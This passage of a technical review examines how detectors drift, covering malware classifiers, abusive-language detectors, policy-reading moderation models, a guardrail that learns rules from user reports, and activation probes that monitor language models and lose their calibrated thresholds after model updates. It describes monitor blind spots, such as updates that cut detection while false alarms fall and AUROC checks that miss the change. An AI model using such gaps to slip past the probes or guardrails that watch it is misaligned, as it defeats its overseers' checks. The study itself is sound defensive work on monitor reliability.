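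Li and Bertino tested LFreeDA on malware from March to December 2024. Each month, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared in the previous month's data. LFreeDA improved accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points over a detector without updates, and came within 4 points of a detector fine-tuned on true labels for every new file.

The test was easier than real use in at least two ways. The safe files had no dates and came from clean installations of Windows and common applications, so only the malware could drift over time. The graph data also had about one malicious file for every two safe ones, a much higher share of malware than in the Android tests. Kan and colleagues' results with DroidEvolver are a reason to repeat the experiment with a lower share.

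### Labels used to choose the settings

All of these methods have settings, which are usually chosen by testing which ones work best on labelled data. If those data come from the target domain, the method still depends on target labels, even if it never trains on them.

ADAPT's developers tried 200 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and scored each combination on labelled files from the period just after the training data. For Drebin, they used 11,326 labelled apps from the first half of 2020. The settings included the thresholds and, for neural networks, the number of passes through the data at each update.

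Using earlier labels to prepare for later months is legitimate, and a security company may well have them, but a company with 18 months of labels would normally train its detector on all of them. The division of the data implies that the fixed detector learned only from the first 12 months. If so, ADAPT's advantage may be smaller against a detector trained on all 18.

EMBER is a better test of adaptation without labels, because ADAPT's settings for it came from BODMAS. The gain on EMBER was smaller, with XGBoost's miss rate falling from 11.4% to 8.7% while its false-alarm rate rose from 3.6% to 4.5%. With a random forest as the base model, ADAPT made almost no difference on EMBER and slightly raised the miss rate on BODMAS. Someone without target labels would not know which base model to pick.

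The other methods also relied on labels for some of their settings. Xu compared DroidEvolver's thresholds by detection accuracy, which requires true labels. Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues set MORPH's malware threshold using six months of labelled Android data, but reused it for Windows. Li and Bertino took LFreeDA's training weights from earlier work and fixed the confidence threshold at 95%, but they used true labels of the new files to compare five ways of detecting unusual files and four versions of the final classifier. A user who copies the choices that performed best needs no new labels, but has to assume that they will also perform best on their own files.

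### Buying a few labels

The main alternative is active learning, in which experts label a small number of new files, usually those the detector classifies with the least confidence. *Trident* (2026) still describes it as the most common remedy for drift in malware detection, although it is costly and slow.

Alam, Piplai and Rastogi compared the two approaches using XGBoost and a budget of 50 labels a month. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

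| Method | Drebin | APIGraph |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, no new labels | 57.1 | 73.2 |
| 50 random files labelled each month | 62.5 | 79.2 |
| 50 least certain files labelled each month | 81.3 | 88.7 |
| 50 least certain files labelled each month, plus ADAPT | 81.7 | 89.4 |

Labeling 50 randomly chosen files a month worked better than ADAPT alone, and labeling files the detector was uncertain about worked much better. Adding ADAPT to active learning raised F1 by less than one point, but on APIGraph it cut the miss rate from 15.8% to 9.6% and raised the false-alarm rate from 0.36% to 0.79%. On Drebin, 50 labels a month also beat the 68.3% that XGBoost reached when retrained on every true label. This suggests that the two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison with ADAPT alone is not exact.

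On the 2024 malware, LFreeDA did as well without true labels as a method from *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* did with true labels for 300 new files. On an older benchmark, it matched the same method with 50 labels. It fell short on a third dataset because some classes had too few files to produce good pseudo-labels. Li and Bertino found that LFreeDA worked best with at least 244 new files in each class, so it is least useful when a malware family has just appeared.

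Pseudo-labels can still reduce the number of expert labels needed. With 100 labels a month, MORPH kept roughly the same performance when pseudo-label updates replaced expert labelling every other month. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) combines expert labels with pseudo-labels. Experts first label the most informative files, and the detector is trained on those labels before it assigns pseudo-labels to files it classifies with high confidence. This order reduces the risk that early errors will grow.

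The order matters because self-training can make the detector more confident in its mistakes, which makes active learning less likely to select them for labeling. In the invented example, the new family first scores 0.27, which is fairly uncertain, so an analyst might receive one of its apps to label. After three rounds of self-training it scores 0.10, and many other apps will rank ahead of it for labeling.

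## Abusive-language detectors moved between datasets that define abuse differently

What counts as abusive language depends on the platform and the speaker. One platform removes an insult that another allows, and a slur may be an attack from a stranger but a greeting among friends. A malware detector can usually keep the same rule when the files change, because a program that steals passwords is malware on any computer. When the source and target datasets define abuse differently, someone has to decide which definition the adapted monitor should follow before anyone can judge whether the adaptation worked.

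### Three collections of tweets

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Cross-corpora Abusive Language Detection* (Bose, Illina and Fohr, 2021) tested whether unlabelled tweets could help a detector trained on one of three datasets work on another.

| Collection | What counts as abusive | Share abusive | Typical abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | hate speech or offensive language | 83.2% | explicit and profane |
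| Waseem | sexism or racism | 26.8% | subtle, with little profanity |
| HatEval | hate against women or immigrants | 42.1% | a mixture |

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes hate speech from language that is merely offensive. Its annotators labelled 5.8% of the tweets hate speech and 77.4% offensive. Bose and colleagues needed two classes, so they counted both kinds as abusive. Most of the racist tweets in the Waseem collection had disappeared from Twitter before Bose and colleagues downloaded it, and 99.3% of the remaining abusive tweets were sexist. A tweet in which someone swears at a referee would probably be labelled abusive in the Davidson collection and harmless in the other two.

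### Adaptation mostly lowered the scores

The baseline was HateBERT, a language model already trained on many abusive comments from Reddit. Bose and colleagues trained it on the labelled source tweets and tested it on the target without adaptation. In a second version, they first trained HateBERT to predict hidden words in the unlabelled target tweets, which teaches it the target's vocabulary.

The other four methods are designed to make the domains comparable. PBLM and PERL train a network to predict pivots from the surrounding text. Pivots are words or word pairs that are common in both collections and closely associated with the source labels. HATN and AAD use adversarial alignment. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the abusive and non-abusive classes, in percent.

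| Source → target | No adaptation | Word prediction | PBLM | PERL | HATN | AAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval → Waseem | 66.4 | 68.0 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 60.4 |
| Waseem → HatEval | 57.8 | 56.5 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Davidson → Waseem | 67.5 | 66.7 | 57.2 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 41.5 |
| Waseem → Davidson | 60.1 | 67.1 | 46.5 | 48.3 | 28.0 | 35.6 |
| HatEval → Davidson | 63.8 | 67.8 | 61.8 | 62.6 | 61.5 | 55.2 |
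| Davidson → HatEval | 51.3 | 51.4 | 49.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.4 |
| Average | 61.2 | 62.9 | 54.0 | 56.8 | 51.4 | 49.8 |

All four matching methods did worse on average than no adaptation. When detectors were trained on Waseem and tested on Davidson, both adversarial methods scored below 45.4% macro-F1, which a detector would get by calling every tweet abusive. The difference in the share of abusive tweets between the datasets may explain much of this. If a detector were perfect on Waseem and its features matched exactly across the two datasets, it would flag 26.8% of the tweets in each, although 83.2% of the Davidson tweets are abusive. Even if every flag were correct, its macro-F1 on Davidson would be only 43%.

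Bose and colleagues give a related explanation for the adversarial methods: they align the collections as a whole and ignore the boundary between the classes. For the pivot methods, they measured the share of pivots associated with the same class in both collections. This share was 51.4% from HatEval to Davidson, where PBLM did best, and 18.8% from Waseem to Davidson, where PBLM did worst.

That low figure could reflect the different shares of abuse in the two datasets rather than changes in what words mean. The check divides the number of abusive tweets containing a pivot by the number of non-abusive tweets containing it. A word that is equally common in both classes therefore has a ratio of about 5 in the Davidson collection and 0.37 in Waseem, which the check counts as a conflict.

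The comparison also favoured the baseline, because only the baseline and the word-prediction version started from HateBERT. When Bose and colleagues rebuilt PERL on HateBERT and trained all its layers, its average rose to 60.8%, close to the average without adaptation. The gain from word prediction is also uncertain. It appeared when the model trained on target tweets alone, but two other mixtures of tweets gave averages of 61.4% and 61.0%, and choosing among these options required target labels.

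More recent detectors still transfer badly. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) trained a small language model on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Its macro-F1 was at least 80% on comments from the same dataset but 27.3% on HateCheck, a set of sentences written to test hate-speech detectors. The datasets differ in their texts, annotators and definitions, so the drop cannot be attributed to definitions alone. In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) compared six datasets and found that models did not transfer better between datasets with similar definitions.

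### The same rule or a new one

Suppose a video platform forbids threats, and its users start writing "unalive" instead of "kill". The rule has not changed, so the detector only has to learn a new word. Unlabelled posts can help because they show the new word in the same contexts as the old one. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach* (2021) addresses this kind of problem, in which attacks on different groups use different vocabularies and writers try to avoid detection.

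A detector can work even in another language if the definition of hate speech stays the same, but a shared definition is not always enough. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, trained detectors on datasets in 14 languages. Most of the datasets define hate speech in broadly the same way. A detector trained on Urdu scored 85% on Hindi, as high as one trained on Hindi, but one trained on Bengali scored only 42% on German.

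If a platform opens a forum for a community that has reclaimed a slur and uses it with affection, the same sentence containing that slur should get a different label there. Definitions also differ on whether an insult against white men can be hate speech. In Khurana and colleagues' comparison, two datasets include such dominant groups as targets and two exclude them. A platform can also change its own rule. Neumann and Turk (2026) note in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that X and Meta have reduced enforcement in the name of free speech.

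Researchers sometimes create a labelling-rule shift when they prepare data. The HateXplain dataset labels posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Paschalides and colleagues counted the offensive posts as non-hateful, which made 31% of their test posts hateful. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (2026) counted them as hateful, which made the share 59%, and pooled HateXplain with 15 other datasets. That paper acknowledges that merging hate, offensiveness and abuse is a simplification.

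Unlabelled text is not enough to tell which situation holds. A forum full of slurs may be full of abuse, or it may belong to a community that uses those words for itself. The same posts can fit either explanation, as the home mail could in the two-worlds example.

Target labels are a valid test of a detector only if they follow the rule it is meant to enforce. Suppose a platform forbids hate speech but allows ordinary swearing, and tests its detector on 1,000 tweets from the Davidson collection, with the hateful and offensive classes merged as Bose and colleagues merged them. About 58 tweets are hateful, 774 are offensive and 168 are neither. A detector that follows the platform's rule perfectly flags only the 58 hateful tweets and agrees with 22.6% of the merged labels. If adaptation makes it flag every tweet, agreement rises to 83.2%, even though it no longer distinguishes hate speech from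 speech the platform allows.

Whether an adapted detector should keep its original definition of abuse depends on who has the authority to set the rule. A platform with one worldwide policy should label posts from the new domain by that policy, even if local users disagree with it. If the platform lets communities set their own standards, the labels should come from the community, and keeping the old rule would be an error.

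A detector may not follow the definition it was trained on, so preserving its behaviour does not reliably preserve the rule. Khurana and colleagues tested models on simple examples of what the models' training datasets were supposed to cover, and most of the models failed on some examples. One flagged attacks on white people, although its dataset's definition excluded them. Labels can also break the definition. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a model's predictions differed from 597 of 1,922 HateXplain labels, and two researchers reviewed those 597 labels and judged 335 of them problematic.

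### What an average can hide

Even when the labels follow the right rule, a detector can stop applying part of that rule while its average score improves. The hypothetical platform in this table forbids crude insults and subtle sexism but permits reclaimed slurs. Its detector adapts to 10,000 new posts.

| Posts | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive: crude insults | 800 | 600 | 740 |
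| Abusive: subtle sexism | 200 | 150 | 60 |
| Harmless: reclaimed slurs | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Harmless: everything else | 8,900 | 8,455 | 8,722 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,275 | 9,542 |

Accuracy rises from 92.8% to 95.4%. The overall miss rate falls from 25% to 20%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 5.3% to 2.9%. But the detector now misses 70% of the subtle sexism, up from 25%, and flags 80% of the reclaimed slurs, up from 30%. It has moved towards classifying posts by whether they contain crude words. The platform needs labelled posts from each category to notice this, and a random sample of 500 would contain only about ten posts with subtle sexism and five with reclaimed slurs.

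In Bokaei and colleagues' experiments, pooling the training data from all 14 languages raised scores by 2 points each for English and French and 5 for Spanish, compared with training on each language alone, but lowered them by 16 points each for Persian and Malay. On a platform where most posts are in English, French or Spanish, the average score would still improve. Pooling only languages that transferred well to one another avoided these losses and raised scores by 3 points for Persian and 2 for Malay.

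Detectors' accuracy can vary just as much between groups who speak the same language. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The models' agreement with these annotators was low overall, and for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, nearly every model agreed with them less often than expected by chance.

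One of the moderation models, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. It was still 37% accurate because many of the other uses were derogatory. Its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. A platform that used it to remove posts would also remove those that use these words in a friendly way.

### Policies that the classifier reads

If the operator cannot infer the rule from unlabelled posts, they can write it as a policy and give it to a policy-reading classifier along with each post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the task as estimating the probability that content *C* violates policy *P*. The operator can change the rule by editing *P*, without retraining the model. Neumann and Turk cite OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as an example of such a classifier, but argue that a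 policy in the prompt cannot fully govern what a model does.

Paschalides and colleagues tested how much it helps to give a model the dataset's written definition. They ran seven models on four datasets, with and without the definition. Macro-F1 rose significantly in 8 of the 28 comparisons and fell significantly in 8, and the other 12 were inconclusive. One of the seven models, CoPE, was trained specifically to apply supplied policies, but its agreement fell on three of the four datasets when given the definition.

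The definitions changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts. In one case, almost a fifth of the verdicts changed while macro-F1 moved by less than a point. Some apparent losses may be cases where the model's verdict fit the definition but the dataset's label did not. Paschalides and colleagues recommend labelling the same texts under several definitions, which would help to distinguish these cases from real losses.

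Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, came closer to such a test. They gave two language models tweets from the Davidson collection, first with no policy and then with a permissive one that forbids only explicit dehumanisation. Under their mapping of the labels, the permissive policy allows offensive tweets. With that policy, Llama-3.1-8B still removed 33% of the offensive tweets it had removed at first, and Mistral-7B still removed 18%.

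Barreto and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on a strict policy made the models more resistant to it, but the evidence is weak because they count every unchanged verdict as resistance. For Llama, nearly all the unchanged verdicts were on tweets that were neither hateful nor offensive, which were labeled as allowed in the fine-tuning data.

Amending a policy can also lower violation scores for language that is still abusive. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, another moderation model, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because the model had been flagging too much, and Chance and Chang warn that it may now miss more real abuse.

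Training can make models follow the policy text more closely. *SingGuard*, introduced earlier as a monitor that reads its rules, learned from examples that pair the same content with an edited policy and a recomputed label. A model that has memorised category names fails on such examples. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach to images, having found that existing models often recognise risky content but don't follow a changed policy.

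*AdaGuard* (2026) tested a model that reads policies written by users. With policies of 51 to 100 rules, the model gave the right verdict in 88.4% of cases but identified the exact set of broken rules in only 77.2%. In about one case in nine, it reached the right verdict but misidentified the broken rules.

### Examples that fix the boundary

Examples can settle cases that a written rule leaves vague. HateCheck contains simple sentences for situations such as threats, negated hate and replies that quote abuse to condemn it. Khurana and colleagues tagged each sentence with the features on which definitions disagree, including the group attacked and whether the sentence uses a slur or a stereotype. An operator can use these tags to set the correct answers to match its own policy.

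The operator can run such a set before and after every adaptation. If the operator had tested the detector in the invented table on 50 fixed examples of subtle sexism, the fall in its detection rate would probably have been obvious. However, fixed examples do not include words that come into use later, so a detector could pass all of them and still miss the same abuse in newer language.

Other systems use examples to make the decision itself. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, base verdicts on stored precedents, which suits operators who have only a few examples for each policy. *Case as Judge* (2026) observes that the meaning of a post is fairly stable while policies change. It converts each post into a structured description, retrieves similar past cases and combines their labels. When the policy changes, moderators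 must relabel the cases but can keep the descriptions. The system still has to recognise which differences between two similar posts matter under the new policy.

### Reports from users

An operator may not know in advance which cases its policy fails to cover. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, use corrections from users to find them. LiSA adapts a guardrail, a safety monitor that here decides whether an AI agent's action should go ahead. The underlying model never changes. Instead, the system builds up a memory of written rules in four steps:

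1. Users report wrong decisions and say what the right ones would have been.
2. At the end of each day, a language model turns the new reports into broad rules, such as one that allows sharing public information even for people in confidential jobs.
3. The system groups similar cases from all reports so far. If a group contains both "allow" and "refuse" corrections, it writes narrower local rules. Sharing information with a co-worker may be fine for routine planning, for example, but not when it includes a client's insurance details.
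4. For each new case, the system retrieves relevant rules and adds them to the guardrail's prompt. If it finds none that it can use, the original guardrail decides alone.

A broad rule takes effect only after enough evidence supports it. Suppose *s* reports or later outcomes support the rule and *c* contradict it. LiSA starts by treating every possible accuracy of the rule as equally likely, updates on the evidence, and calculates a value that the accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. The rule is used if this value is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the value is

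0.05<sup>1/(*s*+1)</sup>

This gives 0.22 for one supporting report, just under 0.55 for four and 0.61 for five, so an uncontradicted rule needs five. A rule with one contradiction needs about seven. This test doesn't apply to local rules because they exist to show the guardrail that similar cases have had different answers.

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three benchmarks about privacy and harmful agent actions. With accurate reports, average macro-F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.962. Removing the local rules lowered the final score to 0.931, while removing the evidence test barely changed it (0.959). The test made a larger difference when 20% of the reported labels were flipped at random. The full system then scored 0.917, compared with 0.854 without the test.

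Random flips are the easiest kind of noise for such a test to handle. If each report has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, there is only a 1 in 3,125 chance that five given reports are all wrong. But five friends who dislike a certain kind of post can easily send five matching reports. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong, and that their simulation does not capture this.

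The simulated reports were also unusually complete, because the system received a correction for every mistake it made during the day. Real users report only the mistakes they notice and care about. On a social platform, someone whose post disappears has a reason to complain, but abuse in a private group may go unreported because nobody who sees it objects. A small community may send too few reports to establish any rule, while a large one establishes several in a day. The detector could end up following the preferences of its most active users, and a monthly fall in complaints could make it look successful.

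LiSA's way of counting evidence adds to this risk. It counts every report from the same day with the same correction as support for a new broad rule, whatever the report was about. If the correction in eight of nine reports is to refuse, each refusal rule written that day starts with eight reports for it and one against, which is enough for it to take effect immediately. Operators could reduce the risk by checking each new rule against their own policy before the guardrail uses it. This is practical because LiSA writes its rules as ordinary sentences.

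## Language-model safety probes whose threshold fails after an update

Guardrails like LiSA run a language model to judge each case, which can almost double the cost of a service. An activation probe is a much cheaper monitor. When a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to score the prompt. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as a Gemini model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The findings informed the probes that Google uses in Gemini.

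The simplest kind is a linear probe. It averages each activation over the prompt's tokens, then standardises it using a mean and standard deviation recorded from the training prompts. The score is the sum of these results, each multiplied by a learned weight.

When a developer updates the model, the same prompt produces different activations. The probe therefore receives inputs from a new domain, even if users send the same prompts and the rule for which ones are harmful stays the same. The old model's activations are the source domain and the new model's are the target. This change may not qualify as covariate shift, because a pattern of activations that came from harmful prompts in the old model might come from harmless ones in the new model.

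This case is easier in one respect than the earlier ones, because the labels describe the prompts and so remain correct after the update. An engineer can also run any stored prompt through both the old and new models. A company that kept its labelled prompts can therefore test or retrain the probe on the new model without new labels. The risk is that it does neither, or that it tests the wrong quantity.

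### A shift that leaves AUROC unchanged

Suppose that a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for safe prompts and 4 for unsafe prompts. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of the safe prompts. An update then moves every score up or down by 1.

| Change in every score | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 95.3% | 0.998 |
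| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 99.6% | 0.998 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 75.0% | 0.998 |

Neither shift changes the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. If a service receives a million safe prompts a day, the upward shift raises daily false alarms from 10,000 to about 92,000, which will probably lead to complaints. The downward shift is more dangerous because it raises the miss rate from about 5% to 25% but almost eliminates false alarms, so the probe may seem to have improved.

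A test based on AUROC would not detect either change. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, had little effect on AUROC. Fine-tuning lowered it by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Duan counts a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70, and no probe in the table meets either criterion.

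### Eighteen comparisons

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how probes perform at their old threshold after a model is updated. They studied 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters and tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. For each comparison, they trained probes on the old model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the same probes and threshold to the new model. They averaged the results over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

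The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by at least half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. These five show the range:

| Update | False-alarm rate, new ÷ old | Detection before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base → instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base → first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
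| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The largest rise in the average false-alarm rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral-7B changed from a base model, which continues text, to an instruct model, which follows instructions. The table's ratio is slightly higher than these averages imply because it averages the ratios from separate repetitions. AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 comparisons. None of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

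The update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of the instruct model had the opposite effect. The miss rate rose from 26% to 64%, while false alarms fell by about 95%. This was the only update of its kind, so it does not show how often updates make a probe too permissive.

It is also unclear which kinds of update are most harmful to a threshold. The false-alarm rate went outside the limits in eight of nine comparisons in the study's first group and three of nine in the second. The first group mostly compares base models with instruct models and uses raw prompts, while the second mostly compares successive instruct models and uses their chat format. Shire and Kim warn that either the kind of update or the prompt format could explain the result. When the threshold was instead set for a 5% false-alarm rate, six of the 18 comparisons fell outside the limits.

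A smaller experiment suggests that safety training can be especially disruptive to a probe's threshold. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on either general instructions or a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times its target with the safety data. They suspect that safety training moves the activations of harmless prompts towards those the probe associates with harm. Each figure comes from one training run, but the results give developers a reason to check the probe even after an update meant to make the model safer.

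### Checking the old threshold with stored prompts

The obvious check is to run stored safe prompts through the new model and count how many the probe flags. Shire and Kim also tested an estimate that uses only the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the stored prompts' scores. If *T* is the threshold and *Q*(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution above *z*, the false-alarm rate changes by a factor of about

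*Q*((*T* − *μ*<sub>new</sub>)/*σ*<sub>new</sub>) / *Q*((*T* − *μ*<sub>old</sub>)/*σ*<sub>old</sub>)

In the worked example, the upward shift multiplies the false-alarm rate by 9.2. If the mean instead stayed at 0 and the standard deviation rose to 1.5, the rate would rise to about 6%. Real updates often change both. Changes in the mean and standard deviation together accounted for the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 tests across the second group's updates, compared with 73.0% for changes in the mean alone.

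Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer. They counted an update as damaging if it changed the false-alarm rate by at least a factor of two.

| Check | Damaging updates caught | Other updates cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts flagged | 93.6% | 88.6% |
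| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between two distributions. As a drift alarm, it detected the most damage, but it also went off for almost half of the updates that did little harm.

### Three repairs without new labels

Once a check shows that the false-alarm rate has changed, the simplest repair is to reset the threshold. The engineer runs the stored safe prompts through the new model and chooses the threshold that flags 1% of them. After the upward shift in the worked example, this gives a threshold of 3.326, which restores both error rates. In the nine comparisons in Shire and Kim's first group, resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

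Those averages cover many repetitions, but a company resets its threshold once. With 1,000 prompts, the new threshold depends on about ten high-scoring ones, and the resulting false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points, so it could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. The stored prompts must also resemble the safe prompts that users send now, and contaminated reference data can make the reset ineffective.

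Quantile transfer uses live traffic instead of stored safe prompts. It sets the new threshold so that the flagged share stays the same as before the update, like the simple adjustment described for the mail filter. Shire and Kim tested this with samples of 1,000 prompts, of which 1% were harmful. If the harmful share was still 1% after the update, the false-alarm rate ended up at 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. If the harmful share rose, detection collapsed:

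| Harmful share of traffic after the update | Detection on Aegis 2.0 (7 comparisons) | Detection on WildGuardMix (2 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.5–22.9% | 31.2–32.0% |
| 25% | 3.7–5.0% | 6.1–6.6% |

Before the updates, detection was 37–42% on Aegis 2.0 and 70–71% on WildGuardMix. Flagging a fixed share of prompts causes the misses, and would do so even with perfectly aligned features if unsafe prompts became more common. In the worked example, a probe with the original threshold flags 1.94% of traffic when 1% of prompts are unsafe. If 25% become unsafe and the flagged share stays the same, detection cannot exceed 1.94/25, or 7.8%, even if every flag is correct. A wave of attacks would therefore raise the threshold even if the update had not changed the activations.

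Re-standardisation keeps the old threshold but standardises each activation with the new model's mean and standard deviation. AdaBN, described earlier, does the same inside a network. Re-standardisation works if the prompts used to compute the new values have the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts as the training set, which here was half harmful. When Shire and Kim used the training prompts, the false-alarm rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. When they used live traffic, of which 1% was harmful, the rate was 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on Aegis 2.0 and 22 to 24 times on WildGuardMix. In eight of nine comparisons, this was worse than leaving the probe unchanged.

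Suppose the repair shifts live traffic's scores so that their average matches that of the training prompts. In the worked example, the average is 2 for balanced training prompts and 0.04 for traffic that is 1% unsafe. The repair therefore adds 1.96 to every score, which raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 36%. If the unsafe share of traffic later rises to 25%, the average becomes 1, so the repair adds only 1 and the false-alarm rate is about 9%. A safe user's chance of being flagged then depends on how many attackers are using the service. Balanced training prompts would avoid this problem, but a company that still has them and their labels could retrain the probe instead.

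Duan proposes another repair, realignment, which uses pairs of activations from the same unlabelled prompts to learn a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's. It repaired all 111 stale cases in Duan's test, which required recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing AUROC above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the map, since Duan does not specify one. The false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with ridge regression, and in 13 with a map limited to rotations and reflections. A realigned probe can therefore pass Duan's test and still need a new threshold.

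### Misses after the false-alarm rate is restored

Safe prompts alone can be used to measure the probe's false-alarm rate, but not how many unsafe prompts it detects. Suppose an update raises the scores of safe prompts by 1 but does not change those of unsafe prompts. Resetting the threshold to 3.326 restores the false-alarm rate to 1%, but the detection rate falls from 95% to 75%. AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.983, which is not enough for the probe to count as stale under Duan's criteria.

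Something similar happened with the Mistral update that caused the largest rise in false alarms. On Aegis 2.0, detection fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after Shire and Kim reset the threshold. On WildGuardMix, it fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven comparisons, detection after the reset was close to its old value or higher. These nine comparisons exclude the update that halved detection at the old threshold.

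To measure misses, the engineer must run labelled harmful prompts through the new model. A company that trained the probe itself probably has some, and the labels are still valid. Testing on them can show whether the update reduced detection, but not whether the probe misses new forms of attack.

### Why unlabelled scores cannot settle calibration

Resetting the threshold requires no new labels, but it relies on the earlier judgement that the stored prompts are safe. *Rankings survive, scales drift*, a concurrent study that Shire and Kim cite, examines probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. It shows that any correction based only on unlabelled scores will give miscalibrated probabilities after some possible updates.

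Suppose a probe predicts whether a model's answers are correct. It gives half the answers a score of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, and both scores match how often those answers are correct. After an update, the scores are 0.5 and 0.9. The update may only have added 0.2 to every score, in which case the engineer should subtract it. Or the model may have improved, so that its answers are now correct 50% and 90% of the time and the scores need no adjustment. The unlabelled scores are identical in both cases, so any rule for adjusting them will be wrong in at least one.

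*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives a lower bound on this kind of error. If the unlabelled data cannot show whether the true frequency at a given score is √*δ* above or √*δ* below some value, then every correction of the score has a worst-case excess error of at least *δ*. For example, if answers with the same score might be correct 60% or 80% of the time, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 70%, and its squared error is 0.01 in both cases. Collecting more unlabelled prompts does not reduce this error.

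Standard corrections can also fail for practical reasons. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe that judges whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an external benchmark, the probe was 13.8% accurate at its old threshold and 86.8% accurate at a threshold chosen for the new data, but choosing that threshold required labels. Temperature scaling could not repair the accuracy at a fixed threshold. The usual estimate of label shift did not help either, because it uses the share of inputs the probe flags, and that share came from the threshold that had failed.

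### New kinds of input

The video probe failed because its inputs changed, not because of a model update. Similar problems arise when users write in another language or style. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem. Probes trained on English could rank many problems in other languages, but the same score corresponded to different success rates across languages. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that classify medical statements as correct or incorrect. For one language model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.

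Length can matter even more. Kramár and colleagues used short prompts to train most of their cyberattack probes and to choose the thresholds. They then tested the probes on harmful requests inserted into large codebases, and measured false alarms on long harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
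|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
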